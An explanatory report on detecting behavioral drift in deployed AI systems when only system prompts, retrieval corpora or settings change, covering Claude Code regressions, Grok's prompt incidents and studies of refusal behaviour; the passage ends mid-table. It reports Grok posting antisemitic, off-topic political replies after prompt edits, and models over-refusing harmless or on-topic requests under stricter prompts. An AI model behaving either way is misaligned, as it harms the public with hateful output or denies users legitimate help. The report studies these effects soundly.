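# Detecting Behavioral Drift When Only the System Prompt or Retrieval Corpus Changes

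## What can change in an AI system while the model stays the same?

Behavioral drift is a change over time in the distribution of answers that an AI system gives to the same inputs. A developer can cause drift by replacing the model with a retrained one. Drift can also occur while the model stays the same, because a deployed product also includes standing instructions, a collection of documents to search, connections to other software, and settings that control how the model generates text. Together these parts make up the system's configuration, which is everything besides the trained model that shapes its answers. A release is one fixed combination of model and configuration that users interact with.

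A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 0.75 English words (glossary, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, 2026). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of the unfinished phrase "so long and thanks for", for which a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and every other token less. To produce text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. After "all", the token "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole answer is calculated the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. Since the model computes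 each token's probability from the text before it, a different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, an example from Jurafsky and Martin, has 405 billion of them. The weights stop changing when training ends, and answering questions does not alter them. So if a model with the same weights behaves differently on Tuesday than on Monday, the cause must be the text it received, the software that runs it, or chance.

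### One question, followed through a support assistant

A customer might ask the support assistant on an online shop's website, "My order never arrived. Can I get my money back?" The shop rents its model from a provider and sends requests to it through an API, an interface between programs. The customer's message is a small part of what the model receives.

The shop's software first places a system prompt in front of the question, containing standing instructions, perhaps to stay polite, keep answers short and offer refunds only where the policy allows them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes system prompts as directives that last through a conversation and take precedence over what the user types. In the paper's example, an instruction against copyrighted content overrides a request for a picture of Mario and Luigi. The paper also notes that an operator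 can change such instructions instantly by editing text, without retraining the model or writing new code.

The software then searches the shop's retrieval corpus, which holds its help articles and policies, and pastes the passages that best match the question into the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, by combining the knowledge in a model's weights with a searchable index of Wikipedia. Because the documents are stored separately from the model, the shop can correct an answer by replacing a document, but a bad document can also introduce errors into the answers. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that works from an outdated policy and approves a refund that the current rules prohibit.

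The request also carries a list of tools, which are functions in the shop's own software that the model can call. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide gives the examples of looking up an account and issuing a refund for a lost order. The application sends the prompt with the list of tools, and the model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and its arguments. The application runs the function and sends the result back in a second request. The model then produces an answer or further tool calls. Each tool has a written description, which becomes part of the prompt. OpenAI injects tool definitions into the system message, and the API described in Anthropic's *Define tools* builds a single system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the operator's own instructions. Editing a tool description therefore changes the system prompt.

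The model then generates an answer token by token, often after intermediate reasoning whose length depends on a reasoning-effort setting. A filter checks the text, for example for personal data, before the customer reads it.

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an LLM application into three layers: a shell of ordinary software, an orchestration layer that composes the prompt, and an inference core that contains the model. Ordinary software tests work well on the shell but less well on each layer further in. Faults can also spread between layers. A formatting error in the shell can produce a wrong prompt, which can lead to an odd answer even though the model works as before. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) concludes more generally that behavior comes from the interaction of all the stages, and that the model's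 output is only one of them.

### The answer as a draw from a distribution

A compact way to write all this is

*y* ~ *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*, *D*, *t*, *w*)

The answer *y* is a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on five things: the question *x* (including the conversation so far and any tool results), the system prompt *s* (including tool descriptions), the retrieval corpus *D*, the sampling and serving settings *t*, and the weights *w*. The configuration is (*s*, *D*, *t*). Drift with a fixed model means that, for some question *x*, the distribution of *y* differs between the old and new configurations while *w* stays the same.

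The model receives only the passages that the search returns for *x*, so a new document can affect the answer to a question only if it changes which passages come back. Drift is a change in behavior on the same inputs. If customers start to ask harder questions in December, the average answer gets worse, but this is not drift because *p* has not changed for any single question.

The definition also explains why one changed answer does not prove drift. Suppose the assistant grants the refund in 90% of runs and refuses it in 10%. Even if nobody changes the system, two answers will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is 18%. An unchanged answer does not prove that behavior stayed the same, either. If an edit lowers the rate of granting the refund from 90% to 60%, one answer from before the edit and one from after will still agree 58% of the time.

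An AI system can give different answers to the same input even when nothing has changed. Anyone looking for drift has to measure this run-to-run variation first. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) studies only this baseline, using two small models, gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 or 30 runs for each combination of model and prompt. It includes runs at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness from sampling.

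Too few runs can mislead even careful testers. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts on several Claude models, three to five times each, and saw identical prompts pass every check in one run and fail in another. They also report a database function that passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they take as a sign of a silent change at the provider. They may be right, but with so few runs, the variation they had already found would explain the failure equally well.

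### The kinds of change short of retraining

AI agents carry out tasks through repeated tool calls, and their developers call everything around the model the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found seven subsystems: the loop that alternates between model and action, the code that assembles prompts and communicates with the model provider, the tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and extensions. Any of these can change while the model's weights stay fixed. Eight of the agents had also been in an edition of the study one quarter earlier, and a comparison showed that rules of behavior had moved from the prompt's prose into configuration settings. An operator who monitors only the prompt text will miss changes to those rules.

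The system prompt is the clearest example. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. It removed the line four days later, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Edits can also change which requests a system will fulfill. Neumann and colleagues found that Claude's instructions on creative writing with sexual or violent themes changed within months from permitting it within limits to prohibiting graphic content entirely.

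Tool descriptions look like documentation, and engineers may edit them as casually. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested the effect of adding phrases to a description, such as a claim that the tool was actively maintained. GPT-4.1, now an old model, used the tool with the edited description 75.6% of the time and the one with the original description 6.2% of the time. In a detailed study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues found in October 2026 that rewriting a tool description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Their explanation is that a tool with a false description still runs, and no error signals that the model is using it wrongly.

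The corpus is the part most likely to change without any action by the operator. Fin, the support assistant of the software company Intercom, can draw on a copy of a customer's website, which Intercom usually refreshes every week, according to Sher in *Sync and manage websites*. In *i have build an Tariff agent using copilot studio*, a Microsoft moderator told Ghode (2025) that Microsoft's Copilot Studio re-indexes websites about every 24 hours and that the operator does not need to republish the agent. A colleague in another department who corrects a web page in the evening may therefore change the assistant's answers by the next day, with no record in the assistant's own change history.

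A retrieval corpus can also stay the same when its sources change. Intercom moves sites that are resource-intensive to crawl to a 14-day schedule, and it can pause the refresh for a site that Fin has not used in an answer for 90 days. The old pages stay available to Fin, so its answers stay the same while the facts change. This is a fault but not drift.

The remaining changes are to settings and serving software. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. On March 26 it changed how conversation history was handled, and once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug in that change kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Intermediaries can also make changes. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, had been ignoring one reasoning-effort setting for newer Claude models and began applying it on June 22, 2026.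 If an operator had been sending that setting all along, their requests were handled differently from that day even though they had changed nothing. This group also includes faults. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Some changes are too routine for a release note to mention. In October 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* page listed the current date among the information that the prompt gives Claude at the start of each conversation, which means the prompt changes daily. Other changes go unrecorded in public because the text is private. As of November, the page carries one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used in other chats.

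Xu and colleagues altered the user's request, the written procedures, the carried-over context or the tool descriptions, one at a time, by deleting something needed, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error. Average scores of ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on a set of professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on a set of software tasks. Scores were most sensitive to changes in the procedures on the professional tasks and to changes in the user's request on the software tasks. The results show that corrupting any of these inputs can do damage, but they do not measure the effect of an ordinary, well-meant edit.

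### Did anything change, did behavior change, and does it matter?

A complaint that "the assistant has changed" mixes up three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

An operator who has saved the prompt, document index and settings of two releases can compare them line by line to check whether any of them changed. But these records cover only what the operator controls. The OpenRouter customer's files were identical before and after June 22, and an operator who rents a model cannot inspect its weights. Chishti and colleagues note that new weights, a new safety policy, a new serving system and ordinary randomness can all look alike from outside.

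To tell whether *p* changed, an operator needs repeated answers from both releases and a statistical test to separate a shift from chance. A changed file does not prove that behavior changed. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 does not support the temperature setting, and OpenRouter accepts requests that contain it but silently ignores the value, so changing it has no effect. Operators usually check for changes with a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases that they run on every new release, comparing the results with those of the old one. The suite covers only the behaviors that someone thought to include. Behavioral diffing compares the answers of two releases to find differences that nobody specified in advance. When several things changed at once, engineers use ablation, which means removing or restoring one component, such as a line of the prompt, and running the tests again.

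All of these methods need someone or something to read the answers, because a question can have many acceptable answers and a word-for-word comparison would flag nearly all of them. An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers, or compares two of them, in place of a human reader. Ma and colleagues describe LLM judging as easy to set up and widely used, but caution that users must monitor the judge's consistency and biases.

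The operator has to decide whether the change matters, because measuring *p* does not settle it. Chishti and colleagues define behavioral drift more narrowly than usual, as unintended change that can violate what an application expects, so their definition already includes that decision. But they are right that after detecting a difference, the operator still has to work out which differences are relevant and how large a one to tolerate. For an imagined coding assistant, they suggest a pass rate above 95% for database code, full compliance for output formats and no security violations. Under those limits, a drop of two percentage points could be harmless in the database tests but would block a release in the format tests. A change is material when it exceeds a tolerance, set in advance, on a behavior that someone cares about. A change is a regression when a behavior that was acceptable in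 the old release is worse in the new one.

An average score can hide changes in behavior. If five out of a hundred test cases go from pass to fail and five others go from fail to pass, the score stays the same even though ten results have changed, and the five new failures may all concern refunds. This is why some evaluators report results by slice, a group of similar cases, and set a tolerance for each.

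A company can measure the effects of a change accurately and still misjudge whether the change is worth making. Before Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic thought this was a good trade, but its users disagreed, and it reversed the change after about a month.

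## What happened when companies changed only the instructions or defaults?

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The lower effort setting was the first of three changes that made Claude Code worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic traced users' complaints to these changes, none of which altered a model's weights. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API that other companies use to access the models.

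| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those idle for over an hour, then resumed |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those on any of the three models |

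Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. A message in the program explained the change, and after complaints Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector. Most users still stayed on medium, although they could have changed it with one command.

The bug came from an attempt to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits are available to the model at each turn. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning only once in a resumed session, but the deletion repeated at every turn. The model had less and less of its earlier reasoning to work from, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

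Anthropic added the word limits because Opus 4.7 tended to produce long answers. The new line capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen, and released it with Opus 4.7. Its engineers ran further ablations on the prompt, with a broader set of evaluations, only while investigating complaints. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

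Anthropic does not name that evaluation or say how many runs the figure is based on. The drop is less likely to be due to chance because it was the same on two models. Anthropic also writes that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the damage might have been smaller or larger in a different prompt.

The tests missed the effect of the word limits because the first set of evaluations was too narrow. They missed the bug because it appeared only in resumed sessions and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One experiment ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Human and automated code reviews also missed it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later repeated the automated review and gave it all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

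To users, the three changes looked like one vague decline. Two people using the same model could have had quite different experiences, depending on whether they had raised the effort setting or left a session idle. The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and the third began six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on April 16 got a new model and new instructions together and could not tell which had caused a difference. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback, and it could not reproduce the problems through its own use of the product or its evaluations. It says specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

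Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing what each line contributes. It also promised a trial period and gradual rollout for changes that might make the product less capable. It said it would have more of its staff use the same build as the public and ensure that instructions written for one model reach only that model. It has since cut most of the prompt. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, an Anthropic engineer explained that the newer Fable 5 models work better with fewer instructions and examples.

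### Grok in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone on the social network X can mention @grok in a post and get a public reply. In 2025, xAI had to explain three changes to Grok's instructions.

In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and said that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out. The instruction almost certainly caused the behavior, because users could read it and it describes the behavior exactly.

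In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about why business software is hard to replace. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic" and circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not publish the offending text, so outsiders could not test whether it produced the behavior. Still, such an instruction would explain why Grok raised the same topic in unrelated conversations.

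The July case is harder to interpret because two sets of instructions changed within about two days. On July 6 or 7, xAI edited the published prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a new instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and another not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if they are substantiated. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a software update began appending old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character. xAI disabled the bot that afternoon, after the update had been active for 16 hours.

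Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. After a series of ablations, xAI's engineers blamed three lines from the appended set. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another required it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the response, and the third to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, the line about tone made Grok "prioritize adhering to prior posts in the thread, including any unsavory posts". The problem appeared in X threads that already contained hateful posts, so a test with polite questions would probably have missed it.

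The full statement, reposted on the page *Groks instructies*, lists eleven appended instructions and says the change was independent of the underlying model. According to the statement, no other service using a Grok model was affected, which fits a fault in the bot's configuration. Before releases, xAI had tested the bot and its prompt against a range of user personas on X. After the May incident, the company had promised checks on edits to the prompt, but the July instructions were added through an update to other code.

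Some observers instead blamed the published edit, which permitted Grok to be politically incorrect. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, made this connection and added that Grok's training and the material it collects probably played a role. xAI's account is more specific, but the company did not report how often Grok gave offensive replies with and without each line, or describe a separate test of the published edit. It did restore the permission on July 15, which suggests that it considered the other lines the main problem. The evidence suggests that a configuration change triggered the posts, but it does not show that the same lines would have had this effect on a model with different training.

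A week later the name "MechaHitler" came up again for another reason. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the viral meme about itself. If users asked what it thought, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk. The prompt did not tell it to do that, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Search results and the model's own reasoning caused the behavior, and xAI repaired it by adding an instruction to the prompt that answers must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". An observer who saw only the answers could not have distinguished this cause from the earlier one.

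### Replaying old prompts

In September 2025, The New York Times published an analysis of how xAI's prompt changes had shifted Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the design. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API, each time with one of xAI's past system prompts.

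By July 11, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). In a single left-right score, these shifts would have partly canceled out. The first update after the Hitler posts moved the answers markedly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

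Some of Grok's answers changed completely. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. It described the number of genders as "potentially infinite" under the July 8 prompt, but under the July 11 prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two.

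Replaying prompts is a good way to isolate their effect. If the reporters used one model throughout, the questions *x* and the weights *w* stayed the same and only the system prompt *s* changed, so any difference beyond run-to-run variation must come from the prompt. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, which is further evidence that much of the slant came from the prompt.

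Replaying an old prompt through an API cannot recover what users saw at the time. The API offers only the models available on the day of the test, so May's prompt may run on weights that did not exist in May, and the same instruction can have a different effect on a newer model. On X, Grok also had the surrounding thread as context. A replay of the published prompts would omit the instructions that the July 7 update appended, unless someone added them by hand.

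A more recent study suggests that web search and unpublished instructions still affect Grok's answers, and a comparison of published prompts could miss both. The data company Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked Grok for voting advice on nearly 500 races, and it recommended the Republican in 92% of them, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also found additional instructions, hidden from the user, in some of the requests.

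### How often do system prompts change?

xAI changed Grok's published prompt at least four times between July 6 and July 15, 2025. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, provide a longer record. They analyzed 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of which users had extracted from products or reconstructed. Only 31 were official, all of them published by Anthropic between July 2024 and May 2026.

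Researchers compared each prompt with its successor and counted the words added and removed, so replacing one word counts as two changes. The official prompts for Claude's Sonnet models, which had twelve versions in less than two years, changed by an average of 1,319 words between versions, and those for the Opus models by 1,424. A series of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period changed by an average of 15,049 words, more than ten times as much. Leaked ChatGPT prompts changed by an average of 9,632 words, and leaked Grok prompts by 1,940.

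Part of the gap comes from text that Anthropic leaves out of its official prompts. The researchers had both an official and a leaked prompt for five Claude models, and the leaked ones were 6.6 times as long on average (about 20,200 words against 3,100). Most of the extra text covered tools and how to use them. But length alone would explain a gap of about 6.6 times, and the actual gap is more than ten. The tool sections may change faster than the rest, or the leaks may have captured different parts of the prompt each time. Patsakis and colleagues cannot verify whether the leaked texts are complete or correctly dated, and they treat the higher figure as a sign that the record is unstable. The official figure is therefore safer for the published text, but it probably understates how much of the whole prompt changes.

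Most prompt changes in such a series also coincide with a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) shows changes to the prompt while the model stayed the same. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, and Anthropic was still editing its prompt a year later, with new versions on October 7, October 23 and November 9, 2026. The November edit replaced the names of the newest Claude models and corrected a description of their safeguards. It probably changed few answers on other subjects.

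Other edits are clearly meant to change behavior. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts of Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The new prompt prohibits drawing known characters and quoting book passages, song lyrics or poems, except lyrics and poems first published before 1929. In an example in the prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison entered the same request, Fable 5.1 gave the example's answer almost word for word, including the axolotl. This was a single trial, but such a close match is very unlikely to be chance.

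Other deletions are harder to interpret. Fable 5.1's prompt no longer contains a rule against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) considers whether the rule made conversations end too abruptly or reduced use of the product, but has no data to decide between these explanations. A company may also delete a rule because the model no longer needs it. In April, Willison (2026) noted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic had dropped an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", presumably because the new model no longer overused them. By September the instruction had returned, in the prompt for Fable 5.1. A line can therefore disappear from a prompt without visibly changing the answers, or return to suppress a habit that has reappeared in a new model.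 Patsakis and colleagues studied only the texts, and they leave open whether the differences they counted change what the deployed systems do.

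## Which behaviors does a new system prompt change, and by how much?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, changing the system prompt without changing the model had large effects on how often the model refused requests, how long its answers were, and which of two defensible options it recommended. It had much smaller effects on how well the model distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones or answered science questions. Some instructions had no measurable effect.

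### Refusing more or judging better

If a new prompt makes a model refuse more dangerous requests, the model may have become better at recognizing them. It may also have started to refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, a statistical method that psychologists also use to study eyewitness memory, separates these two possibilities. It needs two rates: *H*, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and *F*, the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. Two quantities follow from them:

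*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 90% gives 1.28 and 10% gives −1.28. The method assumes that each request has a level of apparent danger and that the model refuses when this level exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the average levels of unsafe and safe requests, so a higher *d′* means the model separates them better. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower *c* means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

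Suppose an operator compares an old prompt with two possible replacements:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused (*H*) | Safe requests refused (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Stricter | 97% | 26% | 2.52 | −0.62 |
| Better at judging | 97% | 10% | 3.16 | −0.30 |

A test with only unsafe requests would give both replacements the same score of 97%. But the stricter prompt leaves *d′* almost unchanged and only lowers the threshold. If 10 out of 1,000 requests to a shop's assistant are unsafe, the stricter prompt refuses, on average, less than one more unsafe request and about 158 more harmless ones. The refusal rate over all 1,000 requests would rise from about 11% to 27%, but the operator could not tell from that rate alone which kind of request accounted for the rise.

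Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method to 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority:

- answer directly
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask for clarification
- rely on evidence
- put higher-level instructions first
- treat quoted text as untrusted
- offer safe help
- analyze or transform harmful text without obeying it

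Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts stated when to apply it, and the clearest prompts added a default for uncertain cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten of the models received the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

The prompts mainly moved the threshold. The average *c* was 0.553 under prompts to answer and 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, close to the experiment's average, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The average *d′* differed less, for example 2.46 under prompts to answer and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence, and the direction of the differences varied between models.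 After accounting for model and clarity, the prompt family explained 28.6% of the remaining variation in *c* but 8.0% of that in *d′*.

The choice of model affected discriminability far more than any change of prompt did. The models' average *d′* ranged from 0.98 to 4.08.

Clearer prompts also led to more refusals without better judgment. The average *c* fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with a default added, while *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Gupta and Tanwisuth attribute the extra refusals to clarity, but the clearer prompts also mention refusal more often. For example, the vague prompts for answering directly request only helpfulness, while one of the versions with a default includes an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests. The extra refusals may come from these mentions of refusal rather than from clarity.

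The estimates for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are rough because the researchers gave each only 28 to 30 requests to save money. The main result does not depend on them. Among the other ten models, the prompt family explained 36.0% of the remaining variation in *c* and 6.3% in *d′*.

The method also counts anything other than an explicit refusal as a failure to refuse. If a model answers a dangerous request by asking about the user's purpose, that counts the same as full compliance, though the model has not yet helped. For this reason Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted about 2.4 million responses to a mixed set of requests into six types of behavior. Prompts to ask for clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% under the other prompt families to 47.4%. Prompts to refuse raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%, and prompts to offer safe help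 raised such offers from 2.8% to 6.8%. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned the labels from the responses alone. A human checked 105 labels and agreed with 72, so the direction of these shifts is more reliable than their exact size.

### Keeping an assistant on its topic

A system prompt might improve discrimination more here than in the safety experiment. A model may already have learned to recognize dangerous requests, but only the system prompt specifies which harmless questions a particular company wants its assistant to decline.

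Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, built 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments, by giving models detailed system prompts. They then asked questions within each assistant's job and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also had a model rewrite the unrelated questions so that they looked as if they belonged to the assistant's job. In one experiment they split the system prompt into eight paragraphs and tested it with the first paragraph alone, then the first two, and so on. The results with one paragraph and with all eight were:

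| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5% → 96.3% | 18.4% → 70.7% | 0.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 77.1% → 71.2% | 29.8% → 82.3% | 2.5% → 23.5% |
| Phi 4 15B | 95.9% → 90.2% | 44.4% → 83.9% | 1.6% → 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.0% → 73.6% | 84.8% → 94.7% | 0.6% → 19.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 90.6% → 71.7% | 88.9% → 99.9% | 6.8% → 76.6% |

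In most models, refusal of off-topic questions changed far more than acceptance of on-topic ones. Lei and colleagues conclude that a longer prompt has little influence on how accurately an assistant handles on-topic questions. But they measured whether the assistant accepted a question, not whether it answered correctly, and even Mistral's acceptance rate fell by 19 points. A Mistral-based assistant would have refused more than a quarter of customers' on-topic questions.

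These prompts lowered the threshold for refusing and also improved the assistant's ability to tell disguised off-topic questions from legitimate ones. Applying the same formulas to Mistral, with the disguised questions in place of unsafe requests, gives a *d′* of about −0.2 with a one-paragraph prompt and 1.3 with eight paragraphs. The assistant could not distinguish the two kinds of question with the short prompt but did so moderately well with the full one, although it also refused more of both.

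The content of the added paragraphs probably affected refusals more than their length did. Each paragraph added material such as lists of allowed and forbidden tasks, rules against manipulation, or examples. In all five models, the largest single rise in refusals of disguised questions, or of plain ones, came with the fifth paragraph. Adding text also did not always increase refusals, since Llama refused 80.7% of the plain off-topic questions with seven paragraphs and 70.7% with eight.

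### Where the instruction stands

The position of an instruction may matter as well as its content. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after the user's question, telling the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. With the full system prompt unchanged, the reminder raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of on-topic questions.

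The same reminder did much more harm to some other models. Gemma's acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 73.7% to 37.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. GPT-5 changed little. Its refusal of disguised questions rose by about ten points, and its acceptance of on-topic questions fell by one point. With the reminder, Mistral accepted slightly more on-topic questions in English, but its acceptance in Hindi dropped from 66.6% to 18.6%, which an operator testing only in English would have missed.

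The experiment does not isolate the effect of position, because the reminder also adds a strongly worded instruction. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to also test the same sentence in the system prompt. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

Instructions can also lose influence as a conversation grows. In another test, Lei and colleagues gave models a disguised question that the models were known to accept, then continued the conversation. When Llama acted as a human resources assistant, its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8% after it had accepted one. Testing with single questions would not reveal this change.

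### Roles

Operators often begin a system prompt by assigning the model a role, expecting a model told to be an expert to perform like one. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested this by giving Gemini 3.8 Flash detailed profiles of scientific professions as system prompts. The controls were the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", the profile's opening role sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigor, and a profile from an unrelated field.

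On nine sets of science questions, the matching profile changed accuracy by −0.6 percentage points compared with the one-sentence prompt, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. This is good evidence against a large average effect on these tasks, since more than 4,000 questions were completed under all five conditions. But the profile's answers contained 1.5 to 2.3 times as many tokens, and each successful call cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools, the profile lowered the solve rate from 56.7% to 46.7%, because the model reached its token or time limit more often.

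A fault in the connection to the provider could have made the profession profile look more effective than it was. On one question set, the provider often dropped requests with the short prompt, so only 54.0% of items had a correct answer on the first attempt, compared with 71.6% with the profile. If Kassis had counted the dropped requests as wrong answers, the profile would have seemed to add almost 18 points. The generic and mismatched prompts were about as reliable as the matching profile, so expertise did not explain the difference.

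### Tone and manner

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) covers two studies of a chatbot that helped people think about their careers. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, with a different system prompt in each study. The researchers used language models to label all 17,930 messages, after first comparing the models with human coders.

| Behavior | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
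|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Keep it concise | 3.8 sentences on average | One or two sentences | 2.3 sentences on average |
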